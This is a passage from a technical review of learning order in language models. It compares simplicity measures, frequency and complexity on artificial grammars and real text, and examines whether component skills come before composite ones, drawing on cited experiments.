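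- Tree depth is how far up a grammar tree two words meet. In "the dogs bark loudly", "the" and "dogs" meet one level up, in a noun phrase. "Dogs" and "bark" meet two levels up, in the whole sentence.
- Interaction order is the number of tokens that a pattern relates at once, and n-gram order is the version for neighbouring tokens. If a language allows only AAA, ABB, BAB and BBA, the first two letters together determine the third, but neither helps on its own. The pattern therefore has order three.
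- Sensitivity is the probability that changing one randomly chosen input changes the answer. For three bits, it is 1/3 for a rule that copies the first bit, 1/2 for a majority vote, and 1 for parity, which asks whether the number of 1s is odd.

These measures can rank the same function very differently. Parity is simple by the first two measures, because a short program can compute it and it defines a regular language. But flipping any bit of any string changes the answer, so parity has the highest possible sensitivity and interaction order.

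Artificial languages give the clearest tests of such measures because researchers choose the rules and how often each one applies, whereas nobody knows the shortest description of, for example, the English plural. Researchers can also calculate the lowest loss a model could reach using each part of an artificial grammar, so the loss at which a model plateaus often shows which parts it has learned.

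### "a's before b's" and "equal counts"

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) trained a small transformer on strings of n a's followed by n b's. Every training string obeys both an ordering rule (every a comes before every b) and a counting rule (there are as many a's as b's), so the two rules are equally frequent.

At first, the model spread probability roughly evenly across the 256 possible strings of eight letters. After 600 passes through the data, it favoured strings that obey the ordering rule, including those with unequal numbers of a's and b's. By the end of training, it gave nearly all the probability to aaaabbbb, the only string that obeys both rules.

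Mészáros and colleagues explain this by description length. An ideal learner that prefers short programs would first learn the ordering rule, which they argue is simpler, and then the smaller set of strings that obeys both rules. They did not calculate the length of either program, and the difference is not obvious, since a program that prints n a's and then n b's is hardly longer than one that prints n a's and then m b's. Description length also depends on the programming language, by up to a constant that hardly matters for long objects but can outweigh the difference between two rules as short as these.

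The amount each rule reduces the loss could also explain the order. Of the 256 strings, 9 obey the ordering rule and 70 obey the counting rule. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 256 has a loss of 8 bits per string. Learning only the ordering rule reduces the loss by log₂(256/9), or 4.8 bits, and learning only the counting rule reduces it by log₂(256/70), or 1.9 bits. The gap widens for longer strings. At 256 letters, the longest in the training data, the ordering rule reduces the loss by 248 bits and the counting rule by about 4. A learner that reduced its loss as fast as possible would therefore also start with the ordering rule. Both explanations fit the result, but a count of how often each rule applies does not.

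An LSTM went through the same stages but moved on to the full language sooner. Mamba favoured the ordering rule even before training. This may be weak evidence about simplicity, because a string of eight identical letters obeys the rule, so a random network that happens to prefer one letter would also favour it. Each of these results comes from a single run.

### Transformers do worse on the "simplest" languages

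Mészáros and colleagues also trained models on six languages from three levels of the Chomsky hierarchy. Each language has two rules. The table shows how often the models' completions of ordinary prompts obeyed one of them, and how often random letters did.

| Language | Class | Transformer | LSTM | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b, even number of a's | Regular | 39% | 93% | 50% |
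| b's, then an even number of a's | Regular | 16% | 100% | 47% |
| n a's, then n b's | Context-free | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Nested brackets of two kinds | Context-free | 97% | 96% | 13% |
| n a's, n b's, then n c's | Context-sensitive | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Paired brackets, not always nested | Context-sensitive | 100% | 98% | 13% |

For the transformer, this is nearly the reverse of the Chomsky ranking. The scores show the best each model reached, not when it learned, so they are only indirect evidence about order. The comparison is also uneven because the training data for the languages with n a's and n b's contained every valid string up to the length limit, so a model could have completed the test prompts from memory. The transformer's loss on both regular languages was almost as low as the LSTM's, which suggests that the transformer had learned more than its completions show.

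Both regular languages require the model to track whether the number of a's is even. Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is why the transformer struggled, since earlier work had found parity hard for transformers. Sensitivity predicts this difficulty, but Chomsky class and description length do not.

### Sensitivity

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, trained transformers and LSTMs until they had memorised random yes-or-no labels for 1,000 random 40-bit strings. Sensitivity rose gradually during training in both, and the transformers ended with much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs. Sensitivity also rose when the models learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

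Random labels contain no simple or common rule, so the rise in sensitivity must come from the networks and the way they train. But sensitivity is already low before training in networks with ordinary starting weights, which leaves it little room to fall. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model would learn the less sensitive of two equally useful rules first.

Comparing particular functions gives better evidence. Learning to copy the first bit reduces the loss by exactly 1 bit per answer, and so does learning to compute parity, so the total reduction in loss can't explain why parity is harder. Description length doesn't explain it either. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers generalised almost perfectly on functions that depend on only a few bits, including the parity of 4 bits out of 40. That function takes slightly more information to describe than full parity,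 because the description must include which bits count, but its sensitivity is only 0.1, compared with 1 for full parity.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proposes as the reason that weights computing a sensitive function lie in a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot. In transformers trained on parity, sharpness increased steadily with input length. When one of these transformers learned parity, its sharpness rose as its loss suddenly fell. Transformers trained on a few hundred examples of a random function also generalized to a less sensitive function than the original.

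Predictions also depend on which version of sensitivity researchers use. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights has some strings for which no single-bit change alters the output. A function that copies the first bit has no such strings, so the theory predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn it, but in practice they do at ordinary input lengths. Average sensitivity correctly predicts this, because most single-bit changes to a long string don't affect the first bit.

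### Deeper levels of a grammar usually have weaker correlations

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, studied artificial grammars in which a top symbol expands into two hidden symbols, each of those into two more, and so on down to the visible tokens. Each symbol has m equally likely expansions. Two tokens with the same parent are strongly correlated, and tokens that meet higher in the tree are more weakly correlated. A weak correlation is invisible in a small sample because chance produces correlations of a similar size. The number of training strings needed to detect one at level ℓ is roughly

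P = v × m^(2ℓ − 1)

where v is the number of symbols at each level. With 32 symbols and 8 expansions each, this gives 256 strings for the first level, about 16,000 for the second and about 1 million for the third. When Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on data sets of increasing size, the loss fell in steps near these values. Tree depth therefore predicts how much data each level needs, but only because every extra level weakens the correlations by the same factor.

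*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) cites an earlier result that separates depth from correlation. Choosing the expansions so that the useful correlations disappear makes long strings virtually impossible to learn from, even though the tree has the same shape. Parley and colleagues then let symbols expand into either two or three others, so a network also had to work out where each phrase begins and ends. The amount of data that transformers and convolutional networks needed again grew as predicted from the correlations. However, the networks had to name the top symbol rather than predict the next token, and the study compared amounts of data, not times during a single run.

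Cagnetta and Wyart found a similar relationship in real text. In Shakespeare's plays, the correlation between two characters falls roughly as the distance between them to the power −1.4. Their theory then predicts that a model needs about 7 times as much data to use twice as much context. The losses of transformers trained with different context lengths fitted this prediction, and losses on Wikipedia articles behaved similarly. These results concern distance in the text, which is only loosely related to grammatical depth.

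In *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), small transformers learned all the nested parts of several artificial grammars in parallel rather than from the bottom up. The paper proves that the prediction task allows this, but also shows that a model could in theory learn the parts one after another. The parallel learning must therefore come from the training method and the architecture.

### The same depth, learned in stages or all at once

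Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, kept the depth of a grammar fixed and varied how many likely expansions each symbol has, from a handful in a sparse grammar to many in a dense one. They used the Random Language Model, in which random numbers set the probability of every expansion.

Their strings each had four tokens arranged under a two-level tree, and a transformer had to predict the last token from the other three. The third token was the last token's sibling, meaning they had the same parent. The first two were the last token's cousins, connected to it only through the top symbol.

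On a dense grammar with 48 symbols, the loss fell to the best level possible from the sibling alone. It stayed there until training had run roughly a thousand times as long, then fell again as the model began to use the cousins. On a sparse grammar of the same size, it fell to its final level in one step. With V symbols, the training times grew as follows:

| Grammar | What the model learns | Time grows as | If V doubles |
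|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | To use the sibling | V | 2 times as long |
| Dense | To use the cousins | V³ | 8 times as long |
| Sparse | To use both | √V | 1.4 times as long |

Both grammars have the same number of levels and the same number of interacting tokens, so neither measure can predict whether a model will learn in stages. Description length is a somewhat better predictor, because a sparse grammar has fewer rules to describe and the model learns it faster, but it does not explain why the stages merge.

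The cousins were useful in the sparse grammar even though the plateau was missing. Relative to the sibling, they reduced the loss by more than they did in the dense grammar, which may partly explain why the model learned to use them so soon. In a grammar of intermediate sparsity, the two stages were closer together but still distinct.

Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta also compared transformers with one and two layers. Both models did equally well on sparse grammars, but only the two-layer model reached the best possible loss on the intermediate grammar. This suggests that a model needs an internal representation of the hidden symbols only when it learns the grammar level by level.

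### How the update rule changes the timing

The growth rates V and √V also appeared in a simpler task, predicting the second token of a two-token string from the first. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta explain them with a table of adjustable scores, one for each pair of tokens. The scores for a given first token determine the probability of each second token.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size. When random variation between examples is much larger than the average gradient, a score needs about

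t = D × σ / (η × |μ| × √B)

steps to reach its target. D is the distance it has to move, μ is its average gradient (the signal), σ is the variation between examples (the noise), η is the learning rate and B is the batch size.

In a sparse grammar, a score gets a large gradient only when its first token occurs, which happens in about one of every V examples, so the signal is about 1/V. The variance is also about 1/V, so the noise, which is its square root, is about 1/√V. The ratio of noise to signal is then about √V. The distance the score must move grows only with the logarithm of V, so the learning time grows roughly as √V.

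In a dense grammar, almost every pair occurs with probability near 1/V², and the model has to learn small departures from that value. If a typical departure is C, the signal is C and the noise is 1/V. The score must change by the departure divided by 1/V², so the distance is V²C. Multiplying the distance by noise over signal gives V. C cancels out because a weaker correlation moves the score more slowly but also requires a smaller change.

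Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does not divide by the noise, so the time is D / (η × |μ|). This grows roughly as V for sparse grammars and as V² for dense ones. With V = 100, C = 0.00005 and one example per batch, the two rules give these times, in units of one over the learning rate:

| Grammar | Signal | Noise | Distance | Time with Adam | Time with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.01 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 46 | 460 |
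| Dense | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 |

The dense grammar takes about twice as long to learn as the sparse one with Adam, but about 22 times as long with SGD. A measure that depends only on the grammar cannot predict this difference. The result also limits the claim that stronger patterns are learned first, because with Adam the time to learn the dense grammar does not depend on the strength of the correlation.

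The argument covers only the start of learning and does not explain why the cousins take a time proportional to V³. In the sparse case, it also assumes that the batch is small compared with V, but the transformers in the four-token task trained on batches of 128 strings, with V no larger than 64. The table of scores followed the predicted growth when Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta trained it with batches of two.

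### Broad categories before narrow ones

*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) builds a language with four broad categories of 40 words each. Every sentence has one word from each category in a fixed order, plus a filler word at the start or end. Three of the categories split into halves of 20 words, and a word from one half allows only words from the matching half later in the sentence. The last two categories split again into groups of 10, matched in the same way.

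A tiny transformer separated the broad categories by step 24,000, the halves by step 69,000 and the groups of 10 by step 134,000. On average, a hundred other models learned these distinctions in the same order, and so did models trained with the categories in six different orders. Early mistakes followed the same pattern. At step 15,000, one model correctly ranked all 40 words of the last category above every other word, but within that category it ranked some words that never occur in the given context above others that do.

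These models start learning at the top of a tree, whereas models trained on Cagnetta and Wyart's grammars start at the bottom. The trees are different, since the first sorts words into categories and the second shows how a sentence is built. Even so, depth alone does not predict which end a model will learn first.

The reduction in loss does predict the order here. Knowing which broad category comes next narrows the options from 170 words to 40, which reduces the loss by 2.1 bits at each such position. Knowing the right half reduces it by another 1 bit at each of two positions, and knowing the right group of 10 reduces it by 1 bit at only one.

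### The number of interacting tokens

Rende and colleagues, who used rewritten stories to extend the n-gram results to non-adjacent tokens, also trained simplified transformers on artificial sequences with interactions among up to four tokens. The loss of a three-layer model plateaued first at the level of the best approximation that uses only interactions between pairs of tokens, then at the level of the best one that uses interactions among up to three. The model then learned the full pattern.

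The layers also became active in sequence, starting with the last. Skip connections, which carry the input past the earlier layers, let the last layer relate pairs of tokens by itself. In a two-layer version whose weights all start at zero, only the last layer receives a gradient at first. The order therefore depends partly on the network's architecture. Rende and colleagues found a similar progression, without the distinct pauses, in a BERT-style model trained on Wikipedia text.

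Such stages can occur only if pairs of tokens carry information about the larger pattern. In a pure parity rule they carry none, so there is no partial solution where the model could pause. Edelman and colleagues' copying experiment supports this, since the long plateau disappeared when counts of single symbols carried no information.

In *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a pattern that a model cannot learn from pairs of words alone. Their language has two three-word structures, BAA and ABA, where each letter stands for a category of 20 words. Words from category M appear only with BAA, and words from category N appear only with ABA. Both structures contain two A words and one B word, so a model can distinguish M from N only by relating them to the order of the other words, which involves at least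 three words at once.

A BERT-style model distinguished A words from B words by step 4,000, but didn't distinguish M words from N words until step 39,200. Every sentence with a structure also contained an M or N word, so the second pattern was as frequent as the first. In a control language where both M and N accompanied ABA, the model never distinguished them, even after 15 times as much training. Interaction order predicts that the model would learn the patterns in this order, but so do two other explanations. Distinguishing M from N saves at most 1 bit, while recognising a word as A or B saves about 3 bits or more. The model may also have to recognise the structures before it can learn which words accompany them.

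### Which measures worked

| Measure | Where it predicted the result | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | Ordering rule before counting rule, by an informal argument | Parity, which is easy to describe but hard for transformers |
| Chomsky class | None of these experiments | Transformers did worst on regular languages |
| Tree depth | Dense grammars, and the data needed for each level | Sparse grammars, and nested grammars learned in parallel |
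| Interaction order | Artificial four-token patterns, rewritten text, BAA and ABA | Sparse grammars |
| Average sensitivity | Its rise during training, and the difficulty of parity | No clear failure, but few tests of order |

Interaction order and average sensitivity have been the best predictors, and for yes-or-no functions they are closely related. Any such function can be written as a weighted sum of parities over groups of inputs, with squared weights that add up to one. The average group size, weighted by these squares, equals the sensitivity multiplied by the number of inputs. For a majority vote among three bits, single bits have three quarters of the squared weight and the group of all three has one quarter. The average size is therefore 1.5, three times the sensitivity of 1/2.

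The squared weight of a group is also its squared correlation with the answer. In a function with low sensitivity, single inputs and small groups are therefore strongly correlated with the answer. So even the most successful of these measures does not fully separate a rule's complexity from the strength of its correlations in the data.

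## In real text, is the order set by frequency or by complexity?

Frequency predicts when language models learn individual words far better than complexity does, and it probably also affects how soon they learn grammatical constructions. Complexity matters too, at least in artificial tasks where researchers can control both, but a network can learn a harder task before an easier one if the harder one is common enough. In real text, frequency varies so widely that it could mostly determine the order even if complexity also has a large effect.

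### Where the two explanations disagree

On the frequency hypothesis, a model first learns whatever its training text uses most often, and complexity makes no difference between equally common patterns. On the complexity hypothesis, simple patterns come first even when they are rarer. Two kinds of pattern can separate them:

- Rare but simple: the plural of "zebra" follows the ordinary rule, so a model that knows the rule has little left to learn. The complexity hypothesis predicts that this plural comes early, and the frequency hypothesis that it comes late.
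- Common but complex: nearly every English sentence requires a choice between "a" and "the", but the right choice often depends on whether the reader already knows which thing is meant. Here the two predictions are reversed.

GPT-2 learned verb classes before individual verbs. This may be another case of the second kind, since a class is both more abstract and more frequent than any one verb.

### When models learn individual words

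Chang and Bergen tested five predictors of when their four networks learned 611 common words, and compared the results with the ages at which children first say the same words. Word frequency alone explained 91% to 94% of the variance in when the networks learned the words, and 1% of the variance in when children first said them.

| Predictor | Language models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Higher frequency | Earlier | Earlier |
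| Longer sentences around the word | Later, except in the left-to-right LSTM | Later |
| More letters | Earlier | Later |
| More concrete meaning | No significant effect | Earlier |
| Word class | Nouns and function words later than verbs and adjectives in the left-to-right models, no effect in the others | Nouns first, function words such as "if" last |
| Variance explained by all five | 92% to 95% | 43% |

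The words that all four networks learned early, such as "the" and "of", were among the most frequent 3%, and the words they all learned late, such as "zebra" and "popsicle", were among the least frequent 15%. The effect of word length is surprising because the networks never see letters. Chang and Bergen suggest that short words tend to have more meanings, which could make them harder to predict.

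These results are weaker evidence against the complexity hypothesis than the percentages suggest. Only sentence length comes close to measuring how complex a word's use is, and its effect was in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

The acquisition criterion, halfway between chance and the network's best surprisal, also favours frequency. For the word "for" in the LSTM, the threshold is halfway between 14.9 and 4.4 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 800. "For" is much more common than that in English, so a network can pass the threshold just by matching the word's overall frequency, before learning where the word belongs.

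Chang, Tu and Bergen repeated the analysis for a million individual tokens in context, averaged over five runs of GPT-2. They first measured how much of the variance token frequency explained, then how much the token's 5-gram probability added:

| Outcome | Frequency alone | Added by 5-gram probability |
|---|---|---|
| When the model learns the token | 76.3% | 0.1% |
| Final surprisal | 26.8% | 32.5% |
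| How much the model forgets during training | 8.3% | 14.9% |
| Fluctuation late in training | 24.8% | 5.0% |
| Differences between runs | 19.5% | 4.2% |

Models learned frequent tokens earlier and more stably. Tokens that the preceding four words made likely were also more stable, but models did not learn them earlier, and seemed to learn them very slightly later. This is probably because models only seem to learn the least predictable tokens early, during the unigram stage. Models also learned tokens later after longer contexts and after contexts with rarer words, but each of these effects added only about 0.1%.

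Frequency and 5-gram probability have a correlation of 0.63. Chang, Tu and Bergen removed the shared part from 5-gram probability before adding it to the analysis, so any overlapping effect is credited to frequency. They also used a halfway threshold, so the 76.3% partly reflects how quickly a model matches unigram frequencies.

### The same rule with rare and common words

Grammar allows a stricter test, because researchers can test the same rule on common and rare words. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (Yu, Sie and colleagues, 2020) found that models handled some nouns better than others in tests of agreement and reflexive pronouns. But their performance on a noun was unrelated to its frequency, even though the nouns' frequencies varied ten-thousandfold.

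In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021), Wei, Garrette and colleagues removed from their Wikipedia training data every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, then added back a fixed number of sentences for the singular and plural forms of each verb. They trained nine BERT models, with between 1 and 10,000 sentences per form. The models made fewer agreement errors on a verb form when more of their training sentences contained it.

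Probes suggested that BERT had learned the subject-verb agreement rule but often failed to encode whether a rare verb form was singular or plural. It could identify whether the subject was singular or plural however rare the verb was. The combined errors of the two probes were close to the model's total error. In principle, one sentence such as "All of the dogs dax" is enough to show that "dax" is plural, but BERT needed between 10 and 100 examples, so even this simple addition to a learned rule took repetition.

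Competition between forms had a separate effect. When Wei and colleagues kept one form's frequency fixed and made the other more common, errors on the first form increased, although the probe could still classify it. With unaltered training data, BERT's error rate on nonsense sentences was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the other, and 62.5% when the other form was at least 16 times as common as the correct one.

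These findings may be compatible with the earlier result on nouns. Yu and colleagues may have studied nouns that were common enough for the models to classify, whereas Wei and colleagues included verbs that occurred only once. But both studies tested models only after training, so they show how well a model learns a word rather than when it learns it.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) provides evidence on timing. It compares embedded questions, such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", with pseudo-clefts, such as "Who the dancer is listening to is ...". In both, "who" fills an empty place later in the sentence. Embedded questions are about 15 times as common, according to a count the paper cites from Boguraev and colleagues.

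They traced the mechanism by activation patching, which replaces one part of a model's activations with the corresponding part from a slightly different sentence, such as one with "that" instead of "who", and measures how much the prediction changes. In Pythia-1B, the same few attention heads in the middle layers carried the information in both constructions. The patching effects for embedded questions were close to their final strength by step 4,000 (8.4 billion tokens), while those for pseudo-clefts were still below their final strength at step 10,000 (21 billion tokens).

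The two constructions share a mechanism, so the delay is hard to attribute to a difference in computation. But "who" at the start of a sentence usually introduces a question, which could make pseudo-clefts harder to recognise. The 15-fold figure comes from a small annotated collection of web text, not from Pythia's training data. Kumon and Yanaka also tested no checkpoints between step 10,000 and the last one, so it is unclear whether the delay was twofold or fifteenfold.

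### A model in which frequency sets the order

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the frequency hypothesis into a mathematical model. They suppose that a network learns separate units, called quanta, such as a fact or a small algorithm. A network either has a quantum or does not, and it acquires the most useful ones first. If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount when it is needed, the most useful are those needed most often to predict the text.

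They assume that the frequency of the k-th most common quantum follows a power law:

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

A network that has learned the first n quanta has a remaining loss equal to the total frequency of the ones it lacks, multiplied by the cost of lacking one. Adding up the tail of the power law gives

loss above the minimum ∝ n^(−α)

If the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k, then the number learned after S training steps grows as S^(1/(α+1)), and the loss above the minimum falls as S^(−α/(α+1)). If α = 0.4, the tenth quantum is 25 times as rare as the first and takes 25 times as long to learn. Training for ten times as many steps yields about 5.2 times as many learned quanta and roughly halves the remaining loss. The total loss therefore falls smoothly, although each skill appears suddenly.

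Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this on 500 artificial tasks, each of which was to compute the parity of a different set of three bits. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss followed a power law. But all the tasks had the same complexity, so the experiment could not show whether complexity also matters.

Their test on language was much rougher. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that produced similar gradients. Group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 predicted from how loss changes with model size. They estimated the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The result weakly supports the assumed power law but does not test the order of learning.

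The model leaves out differences in difficulty and the possibility that one skill depends on another. Michaud and colleagues consider discreteness their riskiest assumption, since the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes instead of dropping once. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on the same idea to derive a formula for loss based on model size and the amount of unique text, but this formula also describes total loss rather than order.

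A later experiment contradicts the timing rule, though not the order. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times expected under the rule.

They attribute this to the update rule. In a simplified model, plain gradient descent gave a delay roughly proportional to 1/p. SignGD uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, and the common task determines nearly all the signs while its gradient is larger. Once the network has learned that task, its gradient vanishes and the rare task gets full-sized updates. The rare task then takes about as long to learn as the common one did, however rare it is. Adam falls between the two rules. Frequency can therefore determine which skill is learned first without determining how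 long the second one takes to follow.

### Is simplicity bias a bias towards common patterns?

If frequency explains so much, simplicity may not be needed as a separate explanation. Biderman and colleagues raise this possibility when comparing two biases found in neural networks: the distributional simplicity bias, which favours low-order statistics, and spectral bias, which leads networks to fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. These biases involve different definitions of "simple", and neither straightforwardly generalises the other.

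A preference for common patterns could account for both, if the patterns common in nature or in the data people collect are ones that low-order statistics and slowly varying functions describe well. Biderman and colleagues do not test this idea, but one could do so by making complex patterns more common than simple ones. If the idea is right, networks should then learn the complex patterns first.

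In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with artificial tasks. They began with 64 parity tasks of equal complexity and different frequencies. The correlation between a task's frequency and when the network learned it was −0.80, so the network usually learned more common tasks earlier.

They then built pairs of tasks. The parent task is to compute one parity. The child task combines that parity with another, so it requires more computation. When the data contained 1.1 child questions for every parent question, networks learned the parents first. At 5 to 1, they learned most of the children first, apparently through shortcuts that did not use the parent's answer.

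This is the best controlled evidence against the strict forms of both hypotheses. The model would learn the children first at both ratios if only the number of questions mattered, and the parents first at both if simplicity always took priority. A sceptic could reply that child questions also give practice on the parent's parity, so the parent is the more common pattern at a ratio of 1.1.

Frequency can't explain why transformers have difficulty with the parity of a long string, although the strength of the correlations in the data might.

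### Complexity divided by frequency

Minniti and colleagues propose a rule that includes both factors. Suppose a share p of the examples need a skill, each of them moves the network towards it by an amount s, and the network has a distance d to go. Then

time to learn ∝ d / (p × s) = κ / p

where κ = d/s is the skill's conditional complexity. It depends on what the network already knows. Computing x⁸ directly is hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to do so three times. Under this rule, the switch between ratios of 1.1 and 5 implies that a typical child task was between 1.1 and 5 times as hard to learn as its parent.

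The rule also shows why frequency could dominate in real text. The logarithm of learning time is log κ minus log p, so whichever term varies more explains more of the order. Suppose frequencies typically differ from the average by a factor of 10 and complexities by a factor of 2, independently. Frequency then explains 92% of the variance in log learning time, although doubling a skill's complexity still doubles the time it takes to learn. Chang and Bergen's figures of 91% to 94% are therefore compatible with a substantial effect of complexity.

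However, κ measures how hard a skill is for a particular network at a particular moment, so it isn't fixed in advance. Minniti and colleagues also trained a transformer to write numbers in words, turning 346 into "three hundred forty six". The units it acquired later tended to be rarer and to involve more of its weights, as the rule predicts. But they estimated complexity from the network's own updates, so this result does not show that the order could have been predicted from the task alone.

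Description length gives a more independent measure of complexity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where a more complex feature takes more bits to describe but may save bits on every example. Suppose a complex feature takes 990 more bits to describe than a simple one and saves 0.4 bits per example. It reduces the total number of bits after 990/0.4, or about 2,500 examples. If it helps with only one example in ten, that number rises to about 25,000, so this argument also gives an order set by complexity divided by frequency. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks switched features in the same order as ideal compressors. But the theory concerns the amount of training data available, and the order within a single run could differ.

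### An experiment that crosses the two

A decisive experiment would vary frequency and complexity independently within ordinary pretraining. Researchers could add invented codes to the training text. In a simple code, one symbol would determine the answer, and in a complex one, three symbols would determine it jointly. Each kind would appear at both a high and a low frequency. If the complex codes were 5 times as hard and the rare ones 10 times as rare, the hypotheses would predict these relative learning times:

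| Code | Frequency only | Complexity only | Complexity divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, common | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complex, common | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Simple, rare | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Complex, rare | 10 | 5 | 50 |

The answers would need to have the same length and reduce the loss by the same amount, or the scoring itself could affect the order. The codes should also share no components, so that training on one does not help with another. The experiment would need several runs to measure how much the order varies by chance. It would also need more than one update rule, because the tenfold delay for rare codes might shrink to about twofold under a rule like SignGD.

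Minniti and colleagues used paired tasks, a small version of this design, and note that they have not tested their theory on natural language or large language models. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues worked at a larger scale with their OLMo models, and only the larger models learned tasks that were both rare and complex. That result shows that frequency and complexity both affect which models learn a task, but it doesn't show the order in which a single model learns several tasks.

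## Must component skills come before the skills built from them?

In language models, a composite skill, such as writing a verb's "-ing" form in capitals, usually appears after the simpler skills that researchers combined to make it, but more than a quarter of the cases in the main study were exceptions. Experiments also show that training on one skill can help a model learn another faster. There is much less evidence that a model can never learn a composite skill without its components.

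Calling one skill a prerequisite for another can mean three things, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Models learn the component earlier | Scores on both skills at many checkpoints |
| Learning the component speeds up the composite | Training runs with and without practice on the component |
| Models cannot learn the composite without the component | Runs in which researchers block the component and change nothing else |

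Checkpoints alone can show that a model learned one skill before another, but not that the second skill required the first. The model may have learned the first skill earlier because it is more common in the training text.

### Components and composites across checkpoints

Component skills tend to come before the skills built from them, but not always. Liu, Sun and colleagues made 38 of their 91 tasks by chaining simpler operations, so they could say in advance which components each composite should need. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite appeared no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both. If a composite and its two components came in random order, each outcome would occur about 25 times.

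These numbers probably overstate the tendency. Ties count in favour of the prediction, and they are more likely because the checkpoints are at least 20 billion tokens apart. Composites that a model never learns also count in favour, because they are placed last. Models usually fail to learn the twelve composites that end in a reversed word. If each composite contributes two comparisons, these twelve account for 24 of the 54 successes, and excluding them leaves 30 successes in 52 comparisons. This is only a rough estimate, because it is unclear how nine models and 38 composites produced 76 comparisons.

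All three cases in which the composite came before both components involve the "first letter" task. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested that component on whole sentences, so the answer for "the cat went up the tree" is "t". The composites use single words, as in giving the first letter of the French for "hello", so they don't require finding the start of a sentence.

A model can also pass some composites without carrying out every step. If it translates "hello" as "bonsoir" instead of the expected "bonjour", it fails the translation test but gets the first letter right. Another composite asks for the last letter of "Afghanistan" spelled backwards, which is the first letter of the original word.

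A designer's task tree therefore describes one way to solve a task, and a model may use another. Liu, Sun and colleagues say this about their own tree, and it also applies to larger schemes such as *CurLL*, a benchmark that links 32 broad skills and 128 sub-skills by prerequisites based on how children develop between the ages of 5 and 10.

### Mathematics in school order

School mathematics provides a task tree that was not designed for language models. In *From Next-Token to Mathematics*, Mishra, Poesia and Goodman (2025) generated problems for 44 skills from the US Common Core curriculum for kindergarten to eighth grade, and found that models learned the skills in an order that correlates with the curriculum. AI2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) reports that simple arithmetic appears before algebra in OLMo checkpoints.

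Pythia-12B learned maths skills only partly in the order schools teach them. After 28,000 steps (59 billion tokens), its best skill was adding and subtracting within 5, which is taught in kindergarten. At 57,000 steps, its best skills were still that one, at 37% accuracy, and two kinds of first-grade word problem. About halfway through training, it started to do well on a sixth-grade skill, calculating whole-number powers such as squares and cubes. But only 7 of the 44 skills reached 30% accuracy by the end of training, so the model learned powers without becoming good at most of the skills taught in earlier grades. It may have memorised the small powers as facts.

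A correlation with school order does not show that early skills help with later ones. The model may have learned small sums before algebra because they have shorter answers and are probably more common in text. Early in training, it often repeated the question instead of answering it, so part of the early improvement came from learning to respond at all.

Finished models also depart from the school order in different ways. Gemma 7B and phi-2 had nearly the same overall accuracy, 62% and 63%. Gemma got 94% of multi-digit multiplications right, while phi-2 got 22%. On comparing fractions, Gemma scored 19% and phi-2 scored 90%, so neither skill can be a strict prerequisite for the other.

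### When errors multiply

Components could also appear first because of how researchers score the tasks, just as skills with short answers can seem to come before skills with long ones. If a model gets each of two steps right 70% of the time, with independent errors, it gets both right only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. The composite therefore passes a fixed threshold later, even if learning one skill never helps with another. Here is an invented example in which both components improve at the same rate:

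| Training tokens | Each component | Composite, if errors only multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 100B | 60% | 36% |
| 200B | 75% | 56% |
| 300B | 85% | 72% |
| 400B | 92% | 85% |

With a threshold of 80%, the component skills count as learned at 300 billion tokens and the composite skill at 400 billion, but the model need not have learned anything extra in between.

Researchers could test this explanation by comparing answers to individual questions. Average scores are not enough, because errors on the two steps may fall on the same questions. If a model scores 70% on each step, it could get both right on anywhere from 40% to 70% of questions. The test should use only verbs for which the model can produce both the "-ing" form and the capitals. If it nearly always combines them correctly on those verbs, as in "RUNNING", multiplied errors are enough to explain the delay. If it often fails, it still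 has to learn how to combine the steps.

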